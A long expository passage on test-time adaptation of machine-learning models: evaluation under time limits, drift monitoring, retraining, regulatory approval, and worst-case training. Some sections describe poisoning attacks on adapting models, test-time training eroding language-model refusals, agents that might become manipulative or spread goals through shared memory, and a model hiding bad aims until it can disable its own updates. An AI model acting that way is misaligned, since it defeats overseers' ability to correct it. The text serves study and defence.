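score = share of batches served × accuracy on those batches

The table shows the result when batches arrive about as fast as the frozen model can process them.

| Method | Batches served | Accuracy on these | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
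| Frozen model | 100% | 18.2% | 18.2% |
| New normalisation statistics | 97.2% | 31.7% | 30.8% |
| EATA without its penalty | 41.0% | 45.6% | 18.7% |
| CMF | 25.1% | 46.0% | 11.5% |

A method beats the frozen model only if its accuracy on the batches it serves exceeds the frozen model's accuracy divided by the share of batches the method serves. A method that serves half the batches must therefore more than double the frozen model's accuracy, which is impossible if the frozen model is 60% accurate.

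Under the second kind of limit, the system answers everything, but late answers lose value. Each answer counts for

1 / (1 + d / (T − t₀))

where d is the extra delay, t₀ is the frozen model's processing time, which Tempora sets at 39.9 milliseconds, and T is the total waiting time at which an answer is worth half. Tent adds a delay of about 57 milliseconds. If T is 50 milliseconds, its answers keep only 15% of their value, and its accuracy of 42.9% becomes a score of 6.5%. If T is one second, they keep 94%, and the score is about 40%, well above the 32% for new statistics. Tent is therefore a poor choice for an interactive camera and a good one for sorting photographs in the background.

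The third limit caps the extra computing time, after which the model stops adapting. When the cap was one second per corruption, most gradient methods reached it within about 20 of the 781 batches. All but one then fell to 0.1% accuracy because they had not yet collected reliable normalisation statistics. The exception, a version of SHOT, had kept the source statistics and stayed at 32.2%. This failure looks avoidable, since the other methods could also use better statistics once they stop adapting.

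Sreeram and colleagues compared the methods under every combination of 16 such limits and the 15 corruptions, for 240 comparisons. CMF was less accurate than some other method in 211 of them, but it did harm, meaning it was less accurate than the frozen model, in only 79. EATA without its penalty was the most accurate method in 103, although it never was when time was unlimited.

The total also depends on which limits they included. When batches arrived as fast as the frozen model could process them, the usual ranking of methods did not predict how they ranked (average rank correlation of −0.19). With four times as much time per batch, it predicted their ranking almost exactly (0.97). These figures come from a single run of each method on one type of graphics processor, with default settings.

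### Pictures in a convenient order

Standard tests usually shuffle the pictures, present one corruption at a time and reset the model before the next. In use, the model isn't told when a shift begins. Niu and colleagues tested both situations with a ResNet-50 at the highest severity of ImageNet-C. In the standard test, Tent averaged 42.6% accuracy and EATA 47.8%. When all 15 corruptions were mixed in a single stream of 750,000 pictures, Tent fell to 2.3% and EATA to 26.6%, while the frozen model scored 18.0%. The stream was also much longer than the separate tests, so mixing is probably not the only cause of the drop. At the middle severity, Tent still beat the frozen model on the mixed stream, but only by 1.7 points.

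The order of the test data may suit one method and handicap another. LAME, which works best when successive pictures are related, did worse than the frozen model in all 240 timed comparisons, which used shuffled pictures. An operator who has an old labelled recording can avoid favouring or handicapping a method by replaying the recording in its original order, at its original speed and with settings fixed in advance.

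### Testing whether the data have changed

After release, the operator has to decide whether conditions still resemble those of the replay. The two constructed deployments with identical inputs show that no test on unlabelled data works for every shift, so each method depends on an assumption.

A *drift test* compares recent inputs with a reference sample, such as the first month of use. For a single measurement, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the share of values below each possible cut-off and takes the largest difference. If 40% of the reference patients and 52% of recent patients have a temperature below 37 °C, and no other cut-off gives a larger difference, the result is 0.12. With n patients in each sample, a difference is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds about

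1.36 × √(2/n)

This is 0.061 for 1,000 patients and 0.006 for 100,000. With enough data, even trivial changes are statistically significant. The mildest brightness change in CIFAR-10-C would probably be significant in such a test, although adapting to it did harm. A significant result therefore justifies investigating the change but not adapting the model to it.

Testing many measurements also produces false alarms. A hospital that tests 50 measurements every week at the 5% level should expect two or three false alarms a week even if nothing changes. Testing each one at the 0.1% level keeps the chance of any false alarm in a given week below 5%, but makes small changes harder to detect.

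For gradual shifts, the operator can add up small deviations over time. One common rule is

new sum = max(0, old sum + x − k)

where x is today's value and k is slightly above its normal level. Suppose a model normally flags 20% of patients, k is 22 and the alarm threshold is 12. If the model starts flagging 26%, the sum grows by 4 a day and exceeds the threshold on the fourth day. A single day at 30% adds 8, but the sum then falls by 2 a day and no alarm follows.

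Monitoring also helps only if the monitored quantity can change when the model's performance falls. The risk score for US veterans is designed to flag the top tenth of patients, so the share it flagged stayed the same while its precision fell. Tests on the inputs could have detected a change, since some inputs did shift.

Drift tests assume that accuracy changes only when the monitored data change. This assumption fails under concept shift, for example when a hospital changes its treatment policy but its patients' readings stay the same.

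### Estimating accuracy from confidence or agreement

Another approach is to estimate accuracy directly. If a model is calibrated, its accuracy equals its average confidence, so four predictions with probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.80 and 0.55 should be correct 80% of the time on average. Distribution shift often makes models overconfident, so a more careful version uses labelled source data to set a confidence threshold. If the model is right on 90% of source inputs, the operator finds the confidence level that 90% of source predictions exceed, for example 0.7. If only 75% of predictions on the new data exceed 0.7, the estimated accuracy is 75%.

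This estimate assumes that the share of predictions above the threshold still matches the share that are correct. Under concept shift, the inputs may look the same, so the model is as confident as before and the estimate stays at 90% even if most answers are now wrong.

Adaptation can also break the assumption. Tent raises confidence whether or not its predictions are correct, so a confidence estimate tends to be higher for the adapted model than for the frozen one. Such estimates are also a poor way to compare adapted models with each other. The five DeYO runs, for example, had similar entropy but different accuracy.

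The operator can instead compare two models trained separately on the same source data. Whenever they give different answers, at least one of them is wrong, so

error of model 1 + error of model 2 ≥ rate of disagreement

If two models disagree on 24% of the new inputs, their average error is at least 12%. This lower bound holds whatever the shift, but estimating the actual error requires an assumption about the shift. For example, if disagreement roughly equalled average error on the source data, the operator might assume that the same is true on the new data and estimate an error of 24%.

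That estimate is too low if the models make the same mistakes, which is likely when both learned the same misleading pattern from the source data. Concept shift is the extreme case, because two models that perfectly learned the old labels agree on every input and can both be wrong. Copies of a model that adapt to the same stream are also a poor choice for this test, because they can all end up predicting the same class for every input and so agree completely.

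### Labelling the inputs on which two models disagree

A small number of labels can settle what unlabelled data cannot. To decide whether to adapt, the operator can run an adapted copy in the background while users still receive the frozen model's answers. Wherever the two agree, they are both right or both wrong, so these inputs do not affect the comparison:

gain in accuracy = rate of disagreement × (share adapted is right − share frozen is right)

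Both shares refer to the inputs on which the models disagree. Suppose they disagree on 10% of inputs, and the operator labels a random 50 of these. The adapted model is right on 30, the frozen model on 12, and neither on 8. The estimated gain is 10% × (0.60 − 0.24), or 3.6 percentage points, with a standard error of about 1.2 points. Labelling 50 random inputs from the whole stream would give a standard error of about 4.1 points, because the models would disagree on only about five of them.

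In the earlier example, where either the data moved or the class frequencies changed, the old threshold of 0 and the recentred threshold of 1 disagree only on inputs between 0 and 1. About 86% of the inputs in that range are negative if the data moved, while about 95% are positive if positives became more common. Labelling ten inputs from this range would therefore almost always identify the better threshold.

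The comparison remains valid under concept shift as long as the labels are correct and recent. However, it only identifies the better of two models, and both may be bad. If the correct labels have changed for many inputs on which the models agree, the operator will find this out only by labelling some of those inputs too.

The same caution applies to labelling the inputs about which a model is least certain, a common way to choose examples for further training. Suppose 20% of inputs are uncertain and 80% are confident, and the operator labels 40 of each. If the model is wrong on 30% of the uncertain inputs and 5% of the confident ones, its error is 17.5% in the labelled sample but about 10% on the whole stream (0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5%). Labelling only uncertain inputs could miss a concept shift, because the model may be confidently wrong where the old rule no longer applies.

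Once the operator has labels, they can also use them to improve the adaptation, by choosing a learning rate, as in the experiment by Cygert and colleagues, or by setting a new decision threshold. With more labels, the operator can fine-tune part of the network on correct answers instead of pseudo-labels.

### Deciding when to retrain

Retraining on new labels is the most general remedy, but each new version costs money to label, train and validate. Suppose the extra cost of the model's mistakes is zero just after retraining and then rises by r every month. If retraining costs C and takes place every M months, the average monthly cost is

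C/M + rM/2

As retraining becomes rarer, the first term falls and the second rises. The total is lowest at M = √(2C/r). If a new version costs $32,000 and the monthly cost of mistakes rises by $1,000 each month, the best interval is eight months. If retraining cost four times as much, the best interval would only double, to 16 months.

The calculation assumes that the model deteriorates steadily. An epidemic or a new scanner can make a model fail within days, so a fixed schedule also needs a drift alarm and regular labelling of a random sample of cases. Test-time adaptation may help in the meantime if the change is mainly in how the inputs look and the adapted copy is right more often than the original on labelled cases where the two disagree.

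Retraining also relies on the labelled data resembling future data. Collecting data for longer provides more examples, but older ones may describe conditions that no longer exist. Under concept shift, these older examples are misleading. If the correct answer changed halfway through a year of data, the model is trained on contradictory labels for similar inputs and may learn something in between. The operator should then discard the older labels or give them less weight, even though this leaves fewer examples.

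A model can also make new labels misleading by changing the events it predicts. If a sepsis alert leads doctors to treat a patient early, the patient may never develop sepsis, and the record will show a false alert. A model retrained on such records could learn that the warning signs are harmless. Recording the treatment as well as the outcome helps, but the outcome without treatment remains unknown for every treated patient.

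## Security and approval of a model that changes after release

If a model adapts to a stream of inputs from many users, one user's inputs can change its prediction for another user's X-ray, which cannot happen with a frozen model. An attacker can exploit this, and ordinary use can also alter behaviour that the developers tested before release.

### How one user's inputs affect the others

One user's input can affect another user's prediction in two ways. Methods that recompute the normalisation statistics average over a whole batch, so an unusual picture changes how the network rescales every other picture in that batch. This effect ends with the batch. Methods that take gradient steps also change the model's parameters, so the input's influence can last until the operator resets the model.

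Suppose five pictures produce activations of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 in one channel. The mean is 3, so the picture with the value 4 is above average. If the fifth picture comes from an attacker and produces 40 instead, the mean rises to 10. The other four pictures then fall below average, and later layers may receive a 0 for each of them.

An attacker can make an adapting model misclassify a victim's input without altering that input, by submitting other inputs that the model adapts to. Researchers call this *poisoning*. To fool a frozen model, an attacker normally has to alter the misclassified input itself. Poisoning requires permission to submit inputs, but not access to the training data. It differs from the collapse described earlier, which needs no attacker.

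Methods that adapt the model to each input separately and then restore the original parameters, such as the standard version of test-time training, close both routes. They also prevent the model from learning from the rest of the stream.

### How much damage poisoning can do

*Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* (Wu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) was among the first papers to measure the effect, testing six adaptation methods on batches of 200 pictures. On ImageNet-C, ten malicious pictures per batch made the model give a chosen wrong label to a chosen untouched picture in 92.8% to 99.5% of attempts. With 20 malicious pictures, the error on the other pictures rose from 43–48% to 70–79% for the three methods tested this way. On small pictures in ten classes, attacks with ten malicious pictures succeeded only about a quarter of the time.

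These figures are for an attacker who knows the model's current parameters and can see the other users' pictures. Wu and colleagues give the example of a malicious insider. An outside customer of an online service would normally have access to neither the parameters nor the pictures.

Su, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*, therefore tested a weaker attacker, who knows only the originally released model and sees only the answers to their own inputs. Under these conditions, the 2023 attack raised the average error of seven methods on CIFAR-10-C only from 18.3% to 20.1%. Su and colleagues then designed two stronger attacks for the same conditions. The table gives the error on other users' pictures for five of the methods, with the more damaging new attack in the last column.

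| Method | No attack | 2023 attack, adapted | Stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 43.8% | 43.8% | 43.8% |
| Tent | 19.7% | 26.0% | 73.9% |
| EATA | 18.0% | 18.9% | 45.2% |
| SAR | 18.9% | 19.5% | 26.8% |
| CoTTA | 16.5% | 17.7% | 18.1% |
| ROID | 16.4% | 17.8% | 19.1% |

Under attack, Tent did far worse than the frozen model, and EATA lost all of its advantage over it. SAR, CoTTA and ROID were still much more accurate than the frozen model. CoTTA and ROID both average the model's weights over time, so a single poisoned batch changes the weights only slightly. CoTTA is still not safe in general, since its accuracy fell below the frozen model's on the long CCC streams.

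These results also depend on the severity of the corruption. The frozen model was wrong on 43.8% of the pictures, so adaptation could lose much of its benefit to an attack and still do better than not adapting. Where a frozen model is already 90% accurate, even a weak attack could make adapting worse than not adapting. A low average error also does not rule out a successful attack on one particular input, because a single misread X-ray hardly changes the average.

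### Defences and their cost

One defence replaces the mean with the median, the middle value. In the example with five activations, the median stays at 3 when the attacker's picture raises the mean to 10. Park, Hwang and colleagues (2024) prove in *MedBN* that malicious values can move a mean without limit, but if they are a minority, they can't push the median outside the range of the honest values.

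The proof covers only the centre of the distribution. Normalisation also divides by the spread, which MedBN still computes as an average of squared distances from the median. In the example, the attacker's picture raises the spread from about 1.4 to 16.6, which squeezes the values from the other pictures close together. Park and colleagues also tried using a median for the spread, which resisted attacks well but lowered accuracy substantially, so they kept the average.

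Even so, MedBN helped considerably against an attacker with full knowledge of the model and the batch. When the model only recomputed its normalisation statistics, the success rate of targeted attacks fell from 83.9% to 19.2% on CIFAR-10-C and from 97.8% to 0.4% on ImageNet-C. Without an attack, MedBN raised the error slightly on CIFAR-10-C, from 14.9% to 15.2%, and more on ImageNet-C, from 66.6% to 69.6%.

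In tests on ImageNet-C where the attacker tried to cause as many errors as possible, the median lowered the error on attacked batches from 81.5% to 69.7%, a drop of 11.8 percentage points. On other batches, it raises the error by 2.9 points. It therefore lowers the average error only if the attacker reaches more than about one batch in five (2.9 / (2.9 + 11.8)). An operator might still use the median when attacks are much rarer if a single targeted error could injure someone.

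Skipping uncertain inputs, as EATA and SAR do, does not reliably remove malicious ones. Park and colleagues found that malicious pictures tended to get confident predictions. These pictures made up 20% of each batch before filtering and still at least 15% of what remained afterwards. *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) reports that an attacker with limited knowledge still succeeded about 80% of the time against the median defence, and that filtering by entropy also failed.

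Combining several simple safeguards can work better than any one of them. Su and colleagues started with plain entropy minimisation, which had error rates of 54.1% and 73.9% under their two attacks. Adding an entropy filter reduced these to 46.2% and 35.9%. Also requiring consistent predictions for altered copies of each picture reduced them to 24.0% and 20.1%, and then averaging the model's weights reduced them to 20.2% and 19.8%, about the same as Tent's error rate without an attack. Randomly restoring weights helped when used alone but added nothing to this combination. Su and colleagues designed the first attack to get past entropy filters, which may be why the filter alone helped less against it. An attacker who also planned for the other safeguards might do more damage.

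Wu and colleagues blended the source statistics with those of the batch and used only source statistics in some of the later layers, where the attack had the largest effect. On ImageNet-C, this cut the attack's success rate by about 50% for an ordinary model with almost no loss of accuracy, but a larger number of malicious pictures could still overcome it. Another defense, adversarial training, trains the original model on inputs altered to mislead it. *Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models* (2023) reports that this prevented the damage from poisoning, but also affected the model's performance and required more computation during training.

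SAFER, a newer defence described in *Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (Koziak and Guo, 2026), combines predictions from several views of a picture. It makes several altered copies, each blurred or smoothed to weaken small malicious changes. It then measures how well the features of each view, including the original, agree with those of the others, drops the view that agrees least, and weights the rest by their agreement. If the original has an agreement of 0.1 and three copies have 0.6, 0.6 and 0.8, SAFER drops the original and gives the copies weights of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. The existing adaptation method then learns from the combined prediction.

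Smoothing can also remove details that the model needs, so Koziak and Guo offer a variant that gives the original more weight when it agrees with its copies. They report better resistance to attacks with competitive accuracy on clean data. Running the network on four views instead of one takes roughly four times as much computation. SAFER measures agreement over the whole batch, so the original views might keep a high weight when a few attacked pictures are mixed with many normal ones.

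An operator could also give each customer a separate adapted copy, so that an attacker could harm only their own predictions. This may be practical for language models, because low-rank adaptation adds only a small number of trained parameters per copy. However, each copy then learns from less data. Regular resets, such as RDumb's, limit how long damage to the parameters lasts, but they don't protect against poisoned statistics in the current batch.

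### Why adaptation need not preserve safety behaviour

A model can lose tested behaviour without any attacker, as when SHOT sharply lowered worst-group accuracy on toxic comments. This can happen because the loss a model minimises in use usually doesn't measure the tested behaviour. Tent minimises entropy and TLM minimises the perplexity of users' questions, but neither loss contains a term for refusing dangerous requests or for treating groups of people equally well.

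A small update improves safety only if the gradient of the loss used for the update has a positive inner product with the gradient of a loss that measures safety. The same condition applies to the second task in test-time training, and nothing in the loss used for the update ensures that it holds for safety.

Much of a language model's tested safety behaviour depends on parameters that developers adjusted in the last stages of training. Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails*, found that models answered more harmful requests after weight updates on plain prompts, without any harmful training data. The average share of harmful requests that models answered at least once in ten tries rose from 4% to 17%, although the largest models were almost unaffected.

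A developer can add the missing term, for example a penalty for changing the parameters that matter most for refusals, similar to the one EATA uses against forgetting. Finding these parameters requires a set of requests that the model should refuse, and the penalty protects only behaviour that resembles the examples in that set. The developer would still have to repeat the safety tests on adapted versions, because a good result for the released parameters is only weak evidence that the changed ones are safe.

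### Agents that keep learning on the job

The problem could grow with *continual learning* in language-model agents, programs that use a language model to carry out long tasks with tools. These agents might store what they learn while working, as notes or as changes to their parameters, and use it for months. Researchers argued in 2026 that this would make tests before release less informative. Their argument mainly concerns future systems, and there is little direct evidence for it yet.

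At present, developers can make safety training and testing the last steps before they fix a model's parameters. With continual learning, the model keeps training as it works, on data the developers do not choose. An agent that learns from sales figures might become more manipulative. It might also reconsider its goals during one task and store the conclusion for later ones. If many copies share a memory, a change in one could spread to the rest.

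Developers could test the agent with an artificial memory as long as a real one, but a realistic one is hard to invent in advance because a real memory records months of connected events, in which an early decision leads to a problem and then to a new habit. They could instead test copies of the agent at intervals during use, but this would be expensive. Removing dangerous information from the original training data would also protect less than it does for a model that doesn't change after release, because the agent could learn the information later.

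The risk from updates after release depends on how bounded and how readable they are, both of which are matters of degree. *Bounded* updates keep the agent close to the version that the developers tested, while *unbounded* ones can move it arbitrarily far away. People can inspect *readable* updates, such as notes in plain language, but not *opaque* ones, such as most changes to parameters. Updates that are both unbounded and opaque are the most worrying, because the tests are least informative about the updated agent and nobody can see what has changed.

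If an agent may keep at most 50 short notes, its operator can read them all, delete a harmful one and repeat the tests with the rest. Some risk remains, because even one sentence can change a language model's behaviour a great deal. Notes are also easier to copy than parameters, which could help an unwanted goal spread from one agent to another.

Continual learning could bring safety benefits too. Overseers can also monitor an agent's memory, and what the agent chooses to remember might reveal more about its priorities than its answers do. An agent that persists could also make and keep commitments. Some changes in an agent's values might be improvements, as when people extend moral concern to animals.

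Proposed safeguards include keeping reasoning and memory in plain language, having other models check both for alarming changes, and filtering what the agent stores. For agents that change their parameters, developers could repeat a small amount of the training that instills the intended character, perhaps daily, before each new version goes into use. They could also restrict agents with unbounded updates to internal use or trusted partners. Competition might discourage this restriction, particularly if such agents are much better at difficult research or if others release similar ones openly.

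### Approving changes in advance

Regulators have traditionally approved a particular version of a product. A manufacturer that had to apply again after every update would either update rarely or leave a known fault in place. American and European law both let manufacturers avoid reapplying by describing future changes in the original application.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including many AI programs. Since December 2022, it has had a legal power to approve a *predetermined change control plan* together with a device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without a new application for each. Under the FDA's guidance for AI devices, which it finalised in December 2024, a plan has three parts:

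1. A description of the planned modifications, specific enough for the manufacturer to verify each one.
2. A protocol for the data, retraining, performance tests and release of each update.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together.

The changes must stay within the device's intended use. A plan might therefore allow a program that detects strokes to learn from a new type of scanner, but not to start detecting tumours. The guidance covers manual and automatic updates, and changes for all users or for a single site, such as one hospital. A model could therefore in principle adapt during use, but the manufacturer has to show that its tests can control an update that nobody inspects individually.

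The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach to systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. Before selling such a system, the provider must complete a *conformity assessment*, a check that it meets the law's requirements. A substantial modification normally requires a new assessment. Under Article 43, if a system keeps learning, changes to the system and its performance do not count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them at the time of the first assessment and recorded them in the technical documentation. A general statement that the model will adapt is therefore unlikely to be enough.

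Article 15 requires providers of systems that keep learning to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence future inputs, which the law calls *feedback loops*. Training on pseudo-labels could create such a loop if one round's mistakes become the next round's training data. The article also requires providers to take appropriate measures against attacks, including data poisoning.

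These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses that the AI Act itself lists, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

Both systems suit occasional updates better than continuous ones. A model that takes a gradient step after every batch may go through thousands of versions in a week, and nobody can label new test cases for each. A manufacturer would have to either hold updates back for testing or seek approval for the updating procedure itself, with limits on how far it can change the model. Evidence for such a procedure would have to include tests on long data streams, changing conditions and poisoned inputs, because a test of the starting version covers none of these.

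### A worked plan for a hospital group

Suppose a group of hospitals uses a program that flags X-rays showing a collapsed lung. The released version finds 95% of cases. The hospitals expect to replace their scanners over several years and want the program to adapt. This invented plan uses updates that wait for a test:

| Part of the plan | Rule |
|---|---|
| Permitted change | New normalisation statistics, scales and shifts, computed from X-rays taken on the group's own scanners. All other parameters, the decision threshold and the condition being detected stay fixed. |
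| Acceptance test | One candidate per quarter. It must find at least 184 of 200 newly labelled cases, raise no more than 50 false alarms on 400 X-rays without the condition, and pass a test on stored X-rays from the old scanners. |
| Monitoring | Each week, radiologists label 50 X-rays on which the adapted and released versions disagree, and 50 chosen at random. Drift tests run on the inputs. |
| Rollback | The hospitals restore the last accepted version if the released version is right on at least 33 of the 50 disagreements, or if a radiologist reports a serious fault. |

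Limiting where the X-rays come from prevents outsiders from submitting poisoned ones, though a faulty scanner could still distort the statistics. Testing the updated model on the stored X-rays shows whether it has forgotten what it learned earlier, which matters while some hospitals still use old scanners.

The threshold of 184 out of 200 balances the risk of approving a model that misses too many cases against the risk of rejecting a good one. Suppose the hospitals consider finding fewer than 88% of cases unacceptable. A candidate that finds only 88% would reach 184 by luck about one time in 20. A candidate as good as the released version would pass about 98% of the time.

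Repeated attempts weaken this protection. If the hospitals tested 20 separate candidates that each found 88% of cases, the chance that at least one would pass is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If they reused the same 200 cases, they might also select candidates that happen to suit those cases. The plan therefore allows one candidate per quarter and requires new cases each time. As a result, a hospital with a new scanner may wait up to three months for an update.

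The weekly check works because the program gives only two answers, so when the two versions disagree, exactly one is right. If they were equally good on the X-rays they disagree about, the released version would be right on 33 or more of 50 in less than 2% of weeks. The hospitals should therefore expect about one unnecessary rollback a year. They also need the 50 random X-rays, because both versions could make the same error, which comparing them would not reveal.

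For a rollback to work, the hospitals must save everything the update can change, which here means the normalisation statistics as well as the scales and shifts. A method that stores examples or averages would need those restored too, and an agent with a shared memory would need harmful notes deleted from every copy. The hospitals should also set aside the X-rays used for the failed update until they know what went wrong, since adapting to the same data could recreate the fault.

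Restoring the last accepted version does not correct the answers that the faulty version already gave. If the group takes 10,000 X-rays a week and the versions disagree on 2% of them, radiologists have to look again at 200 X-rays for each week that the faulty version was in use. The hospitals can identify these X-rays only if they ran both versions throughout and kept the answers. The restored version may also do badly on a new scanner, which is why the group adapted the program. In that case, the plan should have the hospitals switch the program off for that scanner and rely on radiologists until a new version passes.

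## How adapting to new data differs from searching for extreme cases

The acceptance test in the hospital plan uses 600 newly labelled X-rays. It can reveal a broad loss of accuracy, but it would almost certainly miss a fault that affects one X-ray in a million. Adapting to the hospital's data is unlikely to correct that fault either, because those data hardly ever contain such an X-ray. Someone has to search for the fault deliberately to find it before it harms a patient.

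Developers can search for extreme cases in two ways. *Stress testing* is a deliberate search for inputs or situations in which a system fails. *Worst-case training* changes the model so that it does better on the hardest inputs or distributions in a set the developers have specified.

### Average loss and worst-case loss

Let ℓ(θ, x) be the loss of a model with parameters θ on an input x. Adaptation tries to lower

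average of ℓ(θ, x) over the current target distribution

When labels are missing, it uses a substitute such as entropy. *Distributionally robust training*, one form of worst-case training, lowers a maximum instead:

largest average of ℓ(θ, x) under any distribution in the stated set

*Adversarial training* applies the same idea to single inputs. The developers state which changes to an input they allow, and training lowers

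average over training inputs x of [largest ℓ(θ, x′) over all allowed changes x′ of x]

These aims can favour different models. Suppose model A is wrong on 2% of adults' X-rays and 40% of children's, while model B is wrong on 4% and 6%. In an ordinary hospital where 1% of patients are children, A is better on average, with an error of 2.4% compared with 4.0% for B. But if the stated set includes a ward where every patient is a child, the worst-case error is 40% for A and 6% for B, so worst-case training favours B. Choosing B lowers average accuracy in the ordinary hospital by 1.6 percentage points.

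The model with the lower worst-case error depends on the range of patient mixes the developers consider. If they assume that children will never exceed 3% of patients, A's worst case is 3.1% and B's is 4.1%, so A is again the better choice. The two models have the same average error when about 5.6% of patients are children. A hospital that adapts could start with A and switch to B when the share passes that point. This would give it the lower average error in both situations, but it would have to notice the change and tolerate the mistakes made before the switch.

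One way to train for the worst case is to give each group a weight and then raise the weight of the group with the higher loss:

new weight ∝ old weight × exp(loss)

If both groups start with a weight of 0.5 and have losses of 0.2 and 1.2, the new weights are 0.27 and 0.73. The model then takes a gradient step on the weighted loss, and the two steps repeat. Developers need labels and must know which group each example belongs to.

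Adversarial training deals with inputs that ordinary data almost never contain. Suppose a classifier multiplies each of 10,000 pixel values by a weight of 0.01 or −0.01 and adds up the results. If every pixel changes by 0.01 in a random direction, most of the effects cancel, and the score typically changes by about 0.01. An attacker who knows the weights can change each pixel by the same amount but choose the directions so that all the effects add up, which changes the score by 1, or 100 times as much. Random camera noise would practically never produce this pattern.

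| | Adaptation | Worst-case training | Stress testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | Low average loss on current data | Low loss on the hardest cases in a stated set | A list of failures |
| What it requires | Inputs from use | A stated set, labels and a way to find its hardest cases | Testers or a simulator, and a way to recognise failures |
| When it acts | During use | Before the release of a version | Before release, and again at intervals |
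| What it can promise | Good average results if its assumption about the shift holds | A limit on the loss within the set, if the search finds the true maximum | Proof that the failures it found exist, but no proof that others do not |

### An input that arrives once in a million decisions

Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions a day and fails on one input in a million. The first such input arrives after 100 days on average. There is a 37% chance that none has arrived by then, and a 5% chance that none has arrived after 300 days. If the model needs 20 examples to learn the right response, collecting them takes about 2,000 days, or five and a half years.

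This estimate favors adaptation because it assumes that somebody labels the examples. Pseudo-labels would repeat the model's mistake. Gradual self-training would not help either if the earlier data contain no milder version of this input.

A team that suspects the weakness can produce examples of it beforehand. If ten testers each find one every half hour, they collect 160 in an eight-hour day and 1,000 in just over six working days.

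Whether searching for extreme cases is worth the money depends on what a failure costs. Suppose a search costs $50,000 and finds the weakness 80% of the time. Suppose also that, without a search, the operator notices the first failure and corrects the model before the second.

| Cost of one failure | Expected cost of waiting | Expected cost of searching first |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | $100 | $50,020 |
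| $10,000 | $10,000 | $52,000 |
| $62,500 | $62,500 | $62,500 |
| $10 million | $10 million | $2.05 million |

Waiting is clearly better for a film recommendation, but searching is better for a braking system. If the model needed 20 failures to learn the right response, searching would be worth the money even if each failure cost only about $3,100. All these figures assume that the operator survives the first failure and can still correct the model.

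### When errors are cheap and retraining is quick

Some AI safety researchers have argued formally that developers do not have to anticipate a shift when a situation is *low-stakes*, meaning that no small number of decisions matters much. Developers can instead keep training the model on the decisions that actually arise. The model may do badly for a while after each change, but the total harm stays tolerable.

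The argument compares the model with an *aligned* one, meaning a model that tries to do what its users want. It has four premises:

1. A single decision can change the value of the outcome by at most ρ.
2. Developers can train the model on all the data so far before it has made k more decisions.
3. They can score each decision by its true effect on the outcome.
4. Over T decisions, the model's *regret*, the loss it accumulates beyond that of the comparison model, grows no faster than √T.

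From these it follows that the total shortfall is at most about ρk√T.

One step in the proof deals with decisions that affect later ones. It scores each decision by the expected value if the model makes that decision and an aligned model makes the rest. Suppose an aligned model would achieve a value of 100. The real model's first decision lowers the expected value to 97, its second leaves it there, and its third lowers it to 95. The shortfalls are 3, 0 and 2, which add up to the total shortfall of 5. A learner that keeps the sum of these shortfalls small therefore keeps the total shortfall small.

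If ρ is $10, k is 100 and the omitted constant is 1, the limit after a million decisions is $10 × 100 × 1,000 = $1 million, or $1 per decision. After 100 million decisions, the limit is $10 million, or 10 cents per decision. The total keeps growing, but the average cost of keeping up with the data approaches zero.

The fourth premise has been proved for convex losses and a fixed comparison model. Neural networks do not have convex losses, so the researchers rely on past experience, which suggests that gradient descent usually works when developers keep retraining on new data. They also argue that poor optimisation would hurt both aligned and unaligned models.

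Test-time adaptation does not satisfy the third premise because it has no labels to score its decisions against. Tent could have very little regret measured by entropy even after it has collapsed. The argument therefore supports regular retraining on good feedback much more than adapting without labels.

A low-stakes system can still do harm. If people cannot judge the effects of its decisions, thousands of small ones could slowly make matters worse without any single decision standing out. The researchers accept this, but they consider the low-stakes case useful because it separates the problem of finding a good score from the problem of preventing sudden disasters.

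### One irreversible error

The bound becomes useless if one decision can destroy everything at stake. Suppose a single wrong decision would end an operation worth $50 million. Then ρ is $50 million, and with the same k the limit after a million decisions is $5 trillion. The operation cannot lose more than $50 million, so the bound rules nothing out. Running the system longer makes the limit larger.

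Average error rates hide the same problem. A model that causes a disaster on the first of a million decisions and makes no mistakes afterwards has an error rate of one in a million. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) therefore require the total probability of catastrophe to approach zero, not just the average per decision. They calculate the chance of avoiding catastrophe by multiplying the chances of getting through each decision safely. With a risk of one in a million per decision, the chance of surviving a million decisions is about 37%. Reducing the risk to one in ten million raises that chance to about 90%.

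Most learning algorithms with proven regret bounds try every action and see what works. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) use a problem they call "Heaven or Hell" to show why this fails. The learner has two untried actions, one leading to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever. Nothing distinguishes them beforehand, so no learner can guarantee a good result without help.

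Some definitions of regret miss this failure because they compare the learner with the best policy starting from the learner's current state. Once the learner has entered Hell, every action is equally bad, so its regret stops growing and it counts as a success. A self-driving car that crashed would likewise count as a success if it then took the best actions still available to it.

### Whether learning during use prevents disasters

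Continual retraining lets developers correct bad behaviour when it appears, but this may not make it safer than releasing a frozen model. When a model that learns during use makes its 1,001st decision, it is in the same position as a model that its developers trained on 1,000 decisions and then released. If training can produce a model that behaves well only while its developers are able to correct it, then training during use can do so too.

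The next update would penalise a harmful 1,001st decision, but too late if that decision caused a catastrophe, which by definition nobody can undo. Errors are also more dangerous when a model trains on real decisions, because this training takes place outside the isolated environment that developers usually use.

One reply is that constant correction could discourage a model with bad aims from acting on them. This is compatible with the equivalence, which concerns what kind of model training produces, not when that model acts. Those who raise the objection accept that bad behaviour might come later, but they do not see the delay as a clear benefit, because early, recoverable misbehaviour would warn the developers and a model that waits for a safe opportunity gives no such warning. Such a model may not even need to cause a disaster in the outside world, since disabling the process that updates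 it would be enough.

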